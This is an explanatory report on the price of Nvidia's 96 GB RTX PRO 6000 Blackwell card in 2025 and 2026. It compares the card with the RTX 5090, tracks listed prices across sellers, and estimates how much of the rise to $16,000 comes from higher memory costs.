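# Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell and the rise of its price to $16,000

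## The card, its memory and how its price is set

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition (RTX PRO 6000) is a graphics card with 96 GB of memory that Nvidia sells for professional desktop computers. Around 12 August 2026, Nvidia raised the card's price on its online marketplace to $16,000. Schilling reported the increase on 12 August in *Nun 16.000 USD*, published on the German site Hardwareluxx. The next day, TechSpot's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000* compared the new price with the roughly $7,600 that shops had asked for pre-orders in early 2025.

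Designers, engineers and film studios buy such cards to draw complicated images quickly. The same hardware also does the arithmetic behind AI models, and its large memory lets people run fairly big models at their own desks. The card is not intended for gamers, as Parvez (2026) wrote in *Why NVIDIA's most powerful GPU is so rarely sold to consumers*. That article appeared in late September, when the card still cost $16,000, and acknowledged that it can beat the GeForce RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card.

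### The chip and its memory

Both cards use the same chip, GB202. A complete GB202 has 192 streaming multiprocessors, blocks of arithmetic units that are, according to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, the closest thing on a graphics chip to the core of an ordinary processor. The RTX PRO 6000 has 188 of them switched on. (Nvidia says once in its white paper on the architecture that the card uses the full chip, but the tables in the same document give 188.) Each multiprocessor contains 128 small units that Nvidia calls CUDA cores, for a total of 24,064. The RTX 5090 has 170 multiprocessors switched on and 21,760 CUDA cores, so the professional card has only about 11% more cores.

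The difference in memory is far larger. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB, three times the 32 GB listed on Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page. Both cards use GDDR7, the current type of graphics memory, in separate modules around the chip. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU price almost doubles, reaching $16,000* (2026) notes that the RTX PRO 6000 has 32 modules of 3 GB each. There are 16 on each side of the circuit board, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell RTX Pro with up to 96GB of VRAM*. The RTX 5090 has 16 modules of 2 GB each.

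The extra modules add capacity but not bandwidth, because on the RTX PRO 6000 two modules share each of GB202's sixteen 32-bit memory controllers. Together, the controllers have 512 data lines that each carry 28 billion bits a second, for a total of 1,792 GB/s, the bandwidth listed on Nvidia's product page. The page also lists a maximum power draw of 600 W and describes the memory as error-correcting, meaning that it can repair a bit that has flipped by accident. Gaming cards have some error correction too. Nvidia's white paper explains that GDDR7 has single-bit correction built in and that it is always on in those cards.

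No other desktop card from Nvidia came close to this capacity until September 2026, when the 84 GB RTX PRO 5500 appeared (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*).

### Three editions for different buyers

Nvidia makes the RTX PRO 6000 in three editions, all with 96 GB of memory and 24,064 cores. They differ mainly in power and cooling, which in practice determines who can use each one.

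| | Workstation Edition | Max-Q Edition | Server Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum power | 600 W | 300 W | 600 W, adjustable |
| Cooling | Fans blow air through the card | Fan on the card | No fan; the server supplies the airflow |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 1,597 GB/s |
| Peak 32-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 126 | 110 | 120 |
| Usual number per machine | 1 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |

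The Workstation Edition is for someone who wants the most from a single card in a desktop computer, such as a 3D artist or an AI developer. In its comparison of the series, Nvidia recommends the Max-Q Edition for workstations that hold several cards. The Max-Q's peak arithmetic speed is about 13% lower than the Workstation Edition's, but it uses half the power. On the Max-Q product page, Nvidia advertises a workstation with four of these cards and 384 GB of memory in total, which might suit a research group or a small company.

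Data centers buy the Server Edition. Nvidia's datasheet lists AI inference (running a trained model to produce answers), rendering and video among its intended uses. When Nvidia (2025) announced the series, it named Cisco, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro as builders of servers with the card, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave among the first cloud companies that would rent it out. The two desktop editions were to go through distributors such as PNY and TD SYNNEX, and then through PC makers. A freelancer with one card and a cloud company with thousands therefore buy through different channels but need much the same chips and memory modules.

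### Why memory capacity matters for AI

A language model is, physically, a very long list of numbers called parameters. To run at full speed, all of them have to be in the card's memory, along with some working memory for the conversation in progress:

memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

A model with 70 billion parameters, a common size for models that people run themselves, needs 70 GB of memory at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter. That fits on the RTX PRO 6000 with 26 GB to spare, but is more than twice what an RTX 5090 can hold.

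Developers usually publish models at 16 bits per parameter, and users can then round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits to save space, which is called quantization. At 16 bits the same model takes 140 GB and does not fit on either card. Nvidia's *Accelerate Large-Scale LLM Inference and KV Cache Offload with CPU-GPU Memory Sharing* describes an attempt to load Meta's Llama 3 70B at 16 bits onto a data-center chip that also has 96 GB, which ended in an out-of-memory error. At 4 bits the parameters take about 35 GB, which is still slightly too much for the RTX 5090. Rounding can reduce accuracy. Nvidia writes in its white paper that good 4-bit methods lose virtually none, though it also sells the hardware that makes 4-bit arithmetic fast.

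Working memory is easy to forget, and it can be large. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in the conversation, the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it need not recompute them for each new token. *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory* (2026) has the calculation for Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, each stored in 2 bytes:

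2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

A conversation of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long novel, then takes 43 GB of memory. Nvidia's engineers give a figure of about 40 GB for the same case and add that the amount grows in proportion to the number of users.

The 8-bit model fits on the RTX PRO 6000, but not with a conversation of the maximum length, because the model takes 70 GB and the conversation 43 GB, for a total of 113 GB. The 26 GB left after loading the model is enough for about 79,000 tokens, or somewhat fewer because the software also uses some memory. At 4 bits, the model and a full-length conversation fit together, taking about 78 GB.

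Someone whose card is too small for a model can split the model across several cards or leave part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, but the second option is slow. According to figures in Nvidia's article, the standard connection between a card and the rest of the computer moves around 130 GB/s, less than a tenth of the rate at which the RTX PRO 6000 reads its own memory. Buyers may therefore pay much more for 96 GB than for 32 GB, even when the chips are nearly equal, because a single 32 GB card is hardly a substitute when the model has 70 billion parameters.

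### What "the price" refers to

Press reports use the term MSRP (manufacturer's suggested retail price) for several different prices of this card. Strictly, an MSRP is a price that the maker announces as guidance for shops, as Nvidia does for its gaming cards. Nvidia announced the RTX PRO 6000 in March 2025 without a price, and Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Price Jumps to $13,250* points out that the card never got a conventional MSRP. The $8,565 that later articles treat as the launch price matches a listing at Connection, an American retailer, which HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Cards With 96GB Of GDDR7* covered at the time. In the same week, TweakTown reported a rise of 87% and TechSpot one of 110% because they measured the increase to $16,000 from different shop prices.

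Even a proper MSRP is only evidence of the price the maker had in mind when it announced the product. The US Federal Trade Commission warns in its guides on price advertising that many people assume a suggested price is what shops generally charge, when the two may differ.

The marketplace price is the one on Nvidia's own online marketplace, and Nvidia can change it on any day. It is the best public evidence of what Nvidia has decided to ask, but it doesn't show how many people pay it. The street price is what a shop asks on a given day, which doesn't show whether anyone bought the card at that price. In June 2026, when the marketplace price was $13,250, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU pricing to $13,250* found the same card for $12,099.99 at Newegg and $13,349 at B&H. Street prices change with stock and demand, so they can show whether the marketplace price is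 out of line with the market. But they are hard to compare, because some of the Newegg listings came from outside sellers and some were for units without retail packaging, meant for computer builders. A shop's price may also be low only because it bought its stock before the last increase.

Large customers negotiate bulk prices privately with Nvidia or a distributor. These prices would be the most useful for working out what Nvidia earns per card, but outsiders cannot see them. Connection's 2025 listing of bulk-packed cards for $8,435, $130 less than boxed ones, was a public offer for different packaging. Evidence is scarcest for the Server Edition, which Nvidia does not appear to sell directly to the public. A cloud company may pay far more or far less than $16,000.

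### Two explanations for the increase

Most accounts attribute the increase to either cost pass-through or scarcity pricing. Cost pass-through is the part of a rise in production cost that a seller adds to the price. Here that cost is mainly memory, which has been in short supply worldwide. Scarcity pricing means charging more because buyers want more cards than are available, whatever the cards cost to make.

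As an invented example, suppose a card costs $4,000 to make and sells for $8,000, a gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) of 50%. If memory then adds $4,000 to the cost and Nvidia passes on exactly that amount, the price rises to $12,000, the profit per card stays at $4,000 and the margin falls to 33%. To keep its 50% margin, Nvidia would have to charge $16,000, which would double its profit per card. The price could also reach $16,000 with no change in cost, because enough buyers will pay it, and the margin would then be 75%.

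In the constant-margin case, a company could truthfully say that it raised the price because memory became more expensive, yet half of the increase would be additional profit, which it could collect only if buyers had no better alternative. Higher memory costs and the lack of alternatives can therefore both explain the same increase, and the useful question is how much each contributes.

Scarcity and cost are also connected further up the supply chain. Memory makers can use their factories for GDDR7 or for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked kind used in data-center AI chips. If AI companies bid up the price of HBM, GDDR7 becomes scarcer too, and Nvidia pays more for each module.

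The card's price rose by $7,435, from $8,565 to $16,000, which is about $232 for each of its 32 memory modules. If memory were the only cause and Nvidia passed on its cost dollar for dollar, a 3 GB module would have to cost $232 more than in early 2025. If Nvidia kept a 50% margin, an increase of $116 would be enough. These estimates are rough because they compare a retailer's price with a marketplace price, but reliable figures for GDDR7 prices would make it much easier to estimate how much of the increase memory explains.

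Nvidia's gross margin should also help distinguish dollar-for-dollar pass-through, which lowers it, from scarcity pricing, which raises it, although Nvidia reports the margin for the whole company, where one workstation card has little effect. Another check is the price of the RTX 5090, which has the same chip and a third of the memory. If memory cost explained the whole increase, the 5090's price should have risen by about a third as many dollars, or roughly $2,500. TweakTown has heard from several sources that 3 GB modules have become substantially more expensive than 2 GB ones, which would make this comparison less exact.

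Cards that sell out at $16,000, or resell for more, would point to scarcity, while unsold cards would suggest that Nvidia had set the price higher than buyers would pay. Rental prices may be the most useful evidence, because a cloud company that bought its cards in 2025 has already paid for their memory. If it can now charge more per hour for those same cards, its own hardware costs are not the reason. The high price of new cards could still contribute by leading would-be buyers to rent instead.

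Much of the press coverage rests on weaker evidence. TweakTown says it is assuming that memory is the main reason for the increase. In June, Gizchina's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Price Jumps to $13,250* (2026) attributed 8% of the increase to cost and 92% to demand, and credited the figures to analysis by Tom's Hardware. They come from a reader's comment under the Tom's Hardware article. The reader guessed, without giving a source, that the card had become about 8% more expensive to make, and concluded that supply and demand must explain the other 92% of the increase. That does not follow, because the 8% is a share of the old production cost, not of the price increase.

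## Listed prices from March 2025 to the end of 2026

American shops mostly listed the RTX PRO 6000 for about $7,700 to $10,000 during its first fourteen months. Nearly all of the rise to $16,000 happened between May and August 2026, when Nvidia raised the price on its marketplace twice. Much of the disagreement about the size of the increase goes back to the spring of 2025, when several prices were circulating, none of them from Nvidia.

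### The first fourteen months

Nvidia showed the card in March 2025 at GTC, its annual conference in San Jose, without announcing a price. The reseller Connection published the first price, listing the boxed Workstation Edition at $8,565.18 and the Max-Q Edition for $4 less. HotHardware noted that Connection had neither in stock, and Connection soon took the listings down.

The week after the conference, the business suppliers Tech-America and Directdial were offering pre-orders at $7,673, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's most expensive Blackwell card gets massive price cut*. TechRadar suspected that the two shared a database, so this may be one seller's price. The "price cut" in the headline was the difference between their price and Connection's, and Nvidia had no public price to cut. In August 2026, TechSpot wrote that the pre-orders came first and the listing at around $8,500 followed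 a month later. That order is wrong, because in March TechRadar was already comparing the pre-orders with Connection's price.

Prices abroad were similar before tax. Wccftech, a hardware news site, found the card in Britain for £7,659.18, or $10,166 at the exchange rate it used. That price included 20% value-added tax, while American prices leave out sales tax. Without the tax, the British price was about $8,470, roughly 1% less than Connection's. The cheapest listing Wccftech found in the European Union was €8,982 with tax.

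By November 2025 the card cost around $9,000 on average and as much as $11,000 at some shops, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's monster RTX PRO 6000 workstation GPU with 96GB GDDR7 drops*. The article reported that Newegg had cut its price by 14%, from $9,299 to $7,999, for a short Black Friday sale. In mid-January 2026 another online shop listed the card at $8,999.99, next to a crossed-out price of $9,899.99, on its product page *NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell 96GB Grafikkarte*.

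By May 2026 the price had started to climb, but unevenly. *NVIDIA's Fastest PRO GPU Is Silently Breaching The $10,000 US Price Barrier*, by Mujtaba for Wccftech, compared five American sellers. Nvidia's own store listed the Workstation Edition at $8,900 but had only the Max-Q in stock. The card was $9,349 at Newegg, $9,449 at Amazon, $9,999 at Micro Center and $11,500 at B&H. Newegg included a free mini PC worth almost $700, so a buyer who had a use for the PC effectively paid about $8,650 for the card, hardly more than Connection's price fourteen months earlier.

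### Two increases in one summer

About a month later, Nvidia's marketplace price was $13,250 for both the Workstation and the Max-Q Edition, which was $4,350 (49%) more than in May. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Is Now Over 50% More* reported a smaller increase of "over 30%" in a month, apparently because Mujtaba started from the $10,000 that some shops had been asking.

Part of this first increase brought Nvidia's price into line with other retailers' prices. In May, B&H listed the card for $2,600 more than Nvidia did. In June, when Tom's Hardware compared prices again, the difference was $99. B&H had raised its price by only 16% in the meantime, and Newegg by 29%. Nvidia's $8,900 had evidently been less than buyers would pay, since other shops could ask more and Nvidia had sold out.

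In August, Nvidia raised the price by another $2,750, to $16,000. It did not comment on the increase, and buyers could not order the card on its marketplace at the time, according to *Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell подорожала до $16 000* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on the Russian site iXBT. The card had also been unavailable there in May, when it was listed at $8,900. The price rose most steeply between those two months. The German prices below suggest that Nvidia's listed price influenced what others charged even though the card was unavailable from Nvidia's own store at both times.

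Nvidia does not seem to have changed the price since. Parvez still gave it as $16,000 in late September, and no report of a later increase or cut has appeared. The most recent street price is for the Max-Q Edition. On 3 December 2026, during its Cyber Week sale, B&H Photo Video's *Professional Series Cards* page listed a Max-Q without retail packaging as in stock for $16,299.99, reduced from $17,499.

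| Date | Seller | Price | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Nvidia | None | Launch without a price |
| March 2025 | Connection | $8,565 | Early listing, no stock |
| March 2025 | Tech-America, Directdial | $7,673 | Pre-order |
| November 2025 | Newegg | $7,999 | Black Friday deal, down from $9,299 |
| January 2026 | Online shop | $9,000 | Street price |
| May 2026 | Nvidia | $8,900 | Marketplace price, out of stock |
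| May 2026 | Newegg | $9,349 | Street price, with a free mini PC |
| June 2026 | Nvidia | $13,250 | Marketplace price |
| June 2026 | Newegg | $12,100 | Street price |
| August 2026 | Nvidia | $16,000 | Marketplace price, no orders possible |
| December 2026 | B&H | $16,300 | Sale price of the Max-Q, down from $17,499 |

### Did the price double?

It depends on the starting point.

| Starting price | Who asked it | Rise to $16,000 |
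|---|---|---|
| $7,600 | Retailers taking pre-orders, early 2025 | about 110% |
| $7,999 | Newegg, Black Friday 2025 | 100% |
| $8,565 | Connection, March 2025 | 87% |
| $8,900 | Nvidia, May 2026 | 80% |
| $13,250 | Nvidia, June 2026 | 21% |

TechSpot's 110% increase and TweakTown's 87% increase both compare a retailer's price with Nvidia's, so they include the difference between sellers as well as the change over time. That difference can be large. In June 2026, Newegg listed the card for $1,150 less than Nvidia did on the same day. Using Newegg's price as the starting point and Nvidia's as the end point would have shown an increase of almost 10%, even if neither seller had changed its price.

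The 80% increase is more reliable because Nvidia set both prices, but the starting price of $8,900 was out of date by the time Mujtaba saw it, as no shop in the comparison would sell the card for so little. Nvidia's 2025 price would be a better starting point, but coverage from that year gives only retailers' prices.

Shop prices can also be compared over time, at least for the Max-Q. Connection listed it in bulk packaging at $8,435.44 in March 2025. B&H's sale price in December 2026 was 93% higher, and its price before the sale was 107% higher. Tech-America and Directdial had offered the Max-Q for $7,673, and B&H's sale price was 112% above that. "Doubled" is about right for someone buying from a shop, but it overstates the rise in Nvidia's own price, which was four fifths.

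Some published percentages don't match the increase from any of these starting prices. TechSpot wrote that the price had already risen by 80% in June, but $13,250 is 74% more than $7,600 and 55% more than $8,565.

### The dispute over the MSRP

The 87% increase would mean more if $8,565 had been Nvidia's own suggested price. Tom's Hardware treated it as such in a June headline that reported a 55% increase "over MSRP", and TweakTown also called it the launch MSRP. But the same Tom's Hardware article describes a card from Nvidia's partner PNY at $11,359.99 as 14% below "the MSRP", which implies an MSRP of $13,250.

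Mujtaba, however, wrote that Nvidia had never given a price, and Darth Sahara agreed. The reports from March 2025 support them, since the $8,565.18 figure came from a shop, Connection, not from Nvidia. Later articles left out the 18 cents, and some also left out the shop's name.

Journalists disagree on the launch price, which is another reason to doubt that there was an MSRP. Mujtaba and the graphics analyst Jon Peddie put it at around $8,000, while TechSpot starts from $7,600. By contrast, Nvidia did announce a price for the RTX 5090, and every article gives it as $1,999 or rounds it to $2,000.

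Nvidia may still have had a price list for resellers. The British price without tax was so close to Connection's that the two sellers may well have started from similar wholesale prices. But a wholesale price list is not a public MSRP, and an "increase over MSRP" for this card is an increase over the price one American reseller listed before it had the card.

### Differences between shops

Tom's Hardware published the fullest available price comparison in June 2026. Nvidia's marketplace listed PNY's version of the Workstation Edition for $11,359.99, almost $1,900 less than Nvidia's own version. Newegg sold the Nvidia version for about $1,250 less than B&H. PNY's card cost $13,645 at Newegg and $14,499 at B&H, so its highest price was 28% above the marketplace price. Choosing the cheapest PNY listing over the most expensive would have saved over $3,000, more than Nvidia's entire increase in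 August, if the cheapest card was in stock.

The Max-Q's price was even less consistent. Nvidia charged the same for it as for the faster Workstation Edition, but at Newegg the Max-Q cost $14,999, about $2,900 more than the Workstation Edition. Connection had priced the two almost identically in 2025. The gap at Newegg may reflect demand for cards that fit four to a machine, or just one outside seller's asking price.

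No outlet seems to have repeated this comparison after the August increase, but prices at two shops allow a rough one. B&H's regular price for the Max-Q rose 25%, from $13,999 in June to $17,499 in December, compared with a 21% increase on Nvidia's marketplace over the summer. B&H's sale price was 16% above its June price.

Listings from the German dealer Serverschmiede show its prices just before and just after Nvidia's change. At the end of July, its *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 96GB GDDR7 PCIe x16 5.0* page listed the 600 W card at €12,455 before tax. By 20 August, its *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell 96GB GDDR7 PCIe x16 5.0* page, with the same product number, listed it at €14,219, or 14% more. The July card came in bulk packaging and the August card in a retail box, which may account for a little of the difference, though the box had added only $130 at Connection. The dealer therefore passed on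 most of Nvidia's percentage increase within about a week.

Including German tax, the August price was €16,921, 88% more than the cheapest EU listing Wccftech had found in the spring of 2025. The two listings come from different sellers, and perhaps from countries with different tax rates, but the increase is close to the 87% rise on Nvidia's American marketplace. Prices evidently rose outside that marketplace too.

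### The RTX 5090 and other cards

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at $1,999, and its price rose faster than the professional card's. In June 2026, Mujtaba found the cheapest one at Amazon for $4,179.95 and the next cheapest at Newegg for $4,199.99. Mujtaba had written in May that prices started at $4,000, but wrote in June that a few models had been available in May for less, mostly $3,600 to $3,800.

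In mid-August, TechSpot put the price of the RTX 5090 at "well over $4,000". By the beginning of September, US prices had risen from around $4,900 to $5,090, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* reported a similar price. In Germany, where Nvidia's suggested price is €2,099, the cheapest card cost over €5,200 on 11 September, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). In both countries, the card was selling for about two and a half times its official price.

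Shortly afterwards, the RTX 5090 disappeared from American online shops. Third-party sellers asked as much as $9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reported that Newegg was selling the card again in mid-November, with 21 models starting at $6,599. At the end of November, Schilling reported in *GeForce RTX 5090: Die Preise fallen wieder* that prices were falling again.

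| Date | RTX 5090, lowest US price | Multiple of launch price | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX PRO 6000 price ÷ RTX 5090 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, early 2025 | $1,999 | 1.0 | $8,565 (Connection) | 4.3 |
| June 2026 | $4,180 | 2.1 | $13,250 (Nvidia) | 3.2 |
| Early September 2026 | $5,090 | 2.5 | $16,000 (Nvidia) | 3.1 |
| Mid-November 2026 | $6,599 | 3.3 | $16,000 (Nvidia) | 2.4 |

The RTX PRO 6000 therefore became cheaper relative to the RTX 5090, even though its price rose by thousands of dollars. It cost as much as four RTX 5090s at launch and less than three in November.

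If memory alone explained the increase, the RTX 5090's price should have risen by roughly $2,500. It had risen by about $3,100 by early September and $4,600 by mid-November. This comparison somewhat understates how much memory could explain, because it measures later street prices against the suggested price of $1,999, and Mujtaba recalls that shops charged more than that almost from the start. An early markup of a few hundred dollars could explain the gap of about $600 in September, but not the gap of about $2,100 in November.

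The prices of smaller professional cards rose too. Connection listed the 24 GB RTX PRO 4000 at $1,481 to $1,546 in 2025. B&H listed it at $3,499.99 before the December sale and $2,999.99 during it, so its price had also roughly doubled. The 32 GB RTX PRO 4500 went from about $2,500 or $2,600 to a regular price of $4,999.99 and a sale price of $4,099.99, and even the sale price was an increase of around 60%. Both cards use a smaller chip, GB203, so a shortage of GB202 cannot be the direct reason for their higher prices.

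At first, the RTX PRO 6000 cost only moderately more than Nvidia's previous top workstation card, the RTX 6000 Ada Generation, which has 48 GB of memory. Tom's Hardware calculated in 2025 that Connection's price of $8,565 was 26% higher than the older card's, which puts the older card at about $6,800. TechRadar found a gap of about $1,100 at pre-order prices. Buyers were paying between $1,100 and $1,800 more for a faster card with twice the memory. At $16,000, the new card costs about 2.4 times what the old one did in early 2025.

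### What the listings leave out

None of these prices comes with sales figures. Nvidia could ask $16,000 for a card that nobody could order from it, and a shop can list a high price for months without finding a buyer. B&H's December page is slightly more informative. The shop had 24 of its 26 professional cards in stock and took $1,199 off the Max-Q, noting "Limited supply at this price". Cards were therefore available at around $16,000, and at least one large shop thought a discount would help sell them. But it was Cyber Week, when shops discount many products, and "in stock" could mean a few cards or hundreds.

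Crossed-out prices are also somewhat suspect. They make a discount look large, and an outsider usually cannot tell how long the shop charged the higher price or whether many people paid it. The online shop that asked $8,999.99 in January also invited customers to request a quote, so even the lower price may have been negotiable.

Bulk prices can differ from listed prices by far more. The RTX PRO 5500 was listed at $17,999 by an American reseller in November 2026, while Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered it for about $11,400 each, or 37% less, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. The same discount would bring the RTX PRO 6000 to around $10,100. It is not publicly known whether any large customer gets such a discount on the RTX PRO 6000, and the Chinese orders were for millions of cards, more than a workstation builder could offer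 to buy.

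## Memory costs and Nvidia's accounts

Contract prices for ordinary computer memory roughly quadrupled between the summer of 2025 and the summer of 2026, if market researchers' forecasts were right. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of GDDR7, a closely related kind of memory, so more expensive memory must account for part of the card's price rise to $16,000. It is harder to say how much, because GDDR7 prices are not public and Nvidia does not report its profit on individual cards.

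The prices of smaller cards allow a rough estimate of how much of the increase is due to memory. If Nvidia passed on the extra cost dollar for dollar, memory accounts for about 30% to 40% of the increase, and perhaps more than half if the card's 3 GB modules have become unusually expensive. If Nvidia raised the price further to keep a gross margin of 50%, memory accounts for most of the increase.

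### How AI data centers made graphics memory scarce

DRAM is the fast memory that holds the data a computer is working on. It includes the main memory in servers and PCs (currently DDR5), the GDDR7 on graphics cards and the HBM in AI chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM. They produce the chips on silicon wafers, and their factories can process only so many wafers a month, so when Samsung uses more of its wafers for HBM, it has fewer left for GDDR7.

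Memory makers had good reason to prefer HBM. It used to cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, according to the market research firm TrendForce, cited in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. Then, in late 2025, demand for AI servers exceeded expectations, and cloud companies began stocking up on ordinary server memory for the next two years. DDR5 prices rose so fast that TrendForce expected most of HBM's premium to disappear by the end of 2026, and some makers moved capacity back to DDR5. By the second quarter of 2026, server DDR5 was more profitable than HBM, according to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026). GDDR7 was therefore losing factory space to ordinary server memory as well as to HBM.

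Graphics memory is especially exposed to this competition because its production processes are similar to those for DDR5. An outlook for early 2026 on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives this as the reason graphics memory stayed scarce even though demand had softened. Demand had softened partly because Nvidia had lowered its sales targets for the "RTX 6000-series", which probably means the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell.

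In July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) reported that the RTX PRO 6000 had not produced the expected surge in demand for GDDR7, the memory it uses, and that weak laptop sales were reducing demand further. Prices rose anyway because memory makers kept moving capacity to other products. GDDR7 seems to have become expensive mainly because its makers could earn more from those products.

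Long-term supply agreements commit much of the factories' output in advance. Some cloud companies have signed such agreements for server memory, and in the second quarter of 2026 the major makers began telling customers how much they could expect in 2027. TrendForce estimated that the supply of server memory modules would grow by only 15% to 20% that year, far more slowly than shipments of the processors that need them. So even customers with enough memory for 2026 had a reason to buy more and store it. These agreements and extra purchases leave less capacity for products with smaller or less certain orders.

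TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) noted in July that all three makers are expanding and new factories are starting up. But a memory factory takes years to build and equip, and its owner will use it to make the most profitable products first. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, predicted in July that 2027 would be the industry's worst year ever and that demand would exceed supply beyond 2030, TechSpot reported. Kwak's company profits from the shortage, and a gloomy forecast encourages customers to sign long contracts. But TrendForce also expects a shortage in 2027, and Nvidia, which has to pay the higher prices, expects them to keep rising.

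### What is known about GDDR7 prices

Large customers buy memory under contracts, often with prices renegotiated every quarter, while smaller quantities are sold on a spot market at daily prices. No dollar price for GDDR7 in either market appears to be public. The best substitute is TrendForce's forecasts for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM.

| Quarter | Forecast rise in contract prices | Price level (third quarter of 2025 = 1) |
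|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 18–23% | 1.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 90–95% | 2.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | up to 63% | 3.9 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 13–18% | 4.6 |

The last column multiplies the upper ends of the forecasts. The final level is 4.1 instead of 4.6 if the lower ends are used for the three quarters with a range.

TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised an earlier fourth-quarter estimate of 8% to 13% and warned that the new one might still be too low. TrendForce (2026) also raised its forecast for the first quarter of 2026, from 55–60% to 90–95%. The second-quarter figure comes from TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*, which added that makers were allocating only limited capacity to graphics memory.

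Micron's average selling price rose by about 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025, the smallest increase among the three big DRAM makers, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. Micron had negotiated its contracts earlier than its Korean rivals. The forecast of 18% to 23% was close for Micron and, if anything, too low for the other two. Wccftech later reported that Micron had opened talks with big cloud companies by asking for 115% to 125% more than in the fourth quarter. Although this was an opening offer, it suggests the forecast of 90% to 95% was not exaggerated.

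GDDR7 prices may not have followed ordinary DRAM prices exactly. TrendForce wrote in July that graphics memory prices had risen alongside the wider market, and in the spring its price-tracking site, DRAMeXchange, had predicted a further increase. The table of contents of another TrendForce report, sold by GII Research, mentions GDDR7 price increases for the full year. None of these sources gives a percentage publicly. SiliconWatch (2026), a website that combines TrendForce's data with its own modeling, puts the price of graphics memory in the third quarter of 2026 at 4.2 times its early 2024 level. That is roughly in line with ordinary DRAM, but the figure deserves little weight because the site doesn't show how much of it is modeled.

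The forecasts also don't cover the first months after the RTX PRO 6000 came out in March 2025, because the series above begins from prices in the third quarter of that year. If memory prices rose during those months, their increase since the launch is larger than the table shows.

The premium for 3 GB modules is also unknown. TweakTown's sources called them substantially more expensive than 2 GB modules but gave no figure. A 3 GB module holds 50% more data, so it would cost more even at the same price per gigabyte. The sources may have meant only that, or they may have meant a higher price per gigabyte.

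### How much of the increase memory can explain

The $7,435 increase comes to about $77 per gigabyte of memory. The added cost of the card's memory is:

added cost = 96 GB × price per gigabyte in 2025 × (price multiple − 1)

If GDDR7 became 4.6 times as expensive and Nvidia passed on the extra cost without markup, the memory would need to have cost about $21.50 per gigabyte, or $65 per module, in 2025 to account alone for the card's whole price increase.

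Nvidia's pricing suggests that the memory cost much less. In April 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card, at $379 with 8 GB of GDDR7 and $429 with 16 GB. Buyers paid $50 for the extra 8 GB, or $6.25 per gigabyte. Nvidia had no obvious reason to sell the extra memory at a loss, so it probably paid no more than that. At $6.25 per gigabyte, 96 GB would have cost $600 in 2025 and $2,760 after a 4.6-fold increase. The $2,160 difference is 29% of the rise in the RTX PRO 6000's price.

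The price of the GeForce RTX 5070, which has 12 GB of GDDR7, provides a second estimate that doesn't depend on TrendForce's forecasts. According to TechSpot, the card cost around $900 in August 2026, up from $549 at launch. That is an increase of $351, or about $29 per gigabyte of memory. Even if memory caused all of that increase, the same amount per gigabyte would add only about $2,800 to the cost of the RTX PRO 6000, which is 38% of its price rise. If GDDR7 had risen by $77 per gigabyte, the memory on an RTX 5070 would have cost $929 more than in 2025, which is more than the price of the whole card.

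| Basis of the estimate | Added cost per GB | Added cost for 96 GB | Share explained, passed on at cost | Share explained, keeping a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti memory price, times 4.6 | $22.50 | $2,160 | 29% | 58% |
| RTX 5070 price increase | $29 | $2,800 | 38% | 76% |
| RTX 5070 increase, plus half again for 3 GB modules | $44 | $4,200 | 57% | 113% |
| Needed to explain the whole rise at cost | $77 | $7,435 | 100% | 200% |

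The estimate with more expensive 3 GB modules assumes, hypothetically, that their price per gigabyte rose 50% more than that of the RTX 5070's 2 GB modules. That price would have to have risen about 2.6 times as much for memory costs, passed on without markup, to explain the whole increase. TweakTown's "substantially" could describe a gap that large, but there is no evidence for one. The estimates could also be too low if sellers of the RTX 5070 absorbed part of their higher costs, or were still selling cards with memory bought at older prices.

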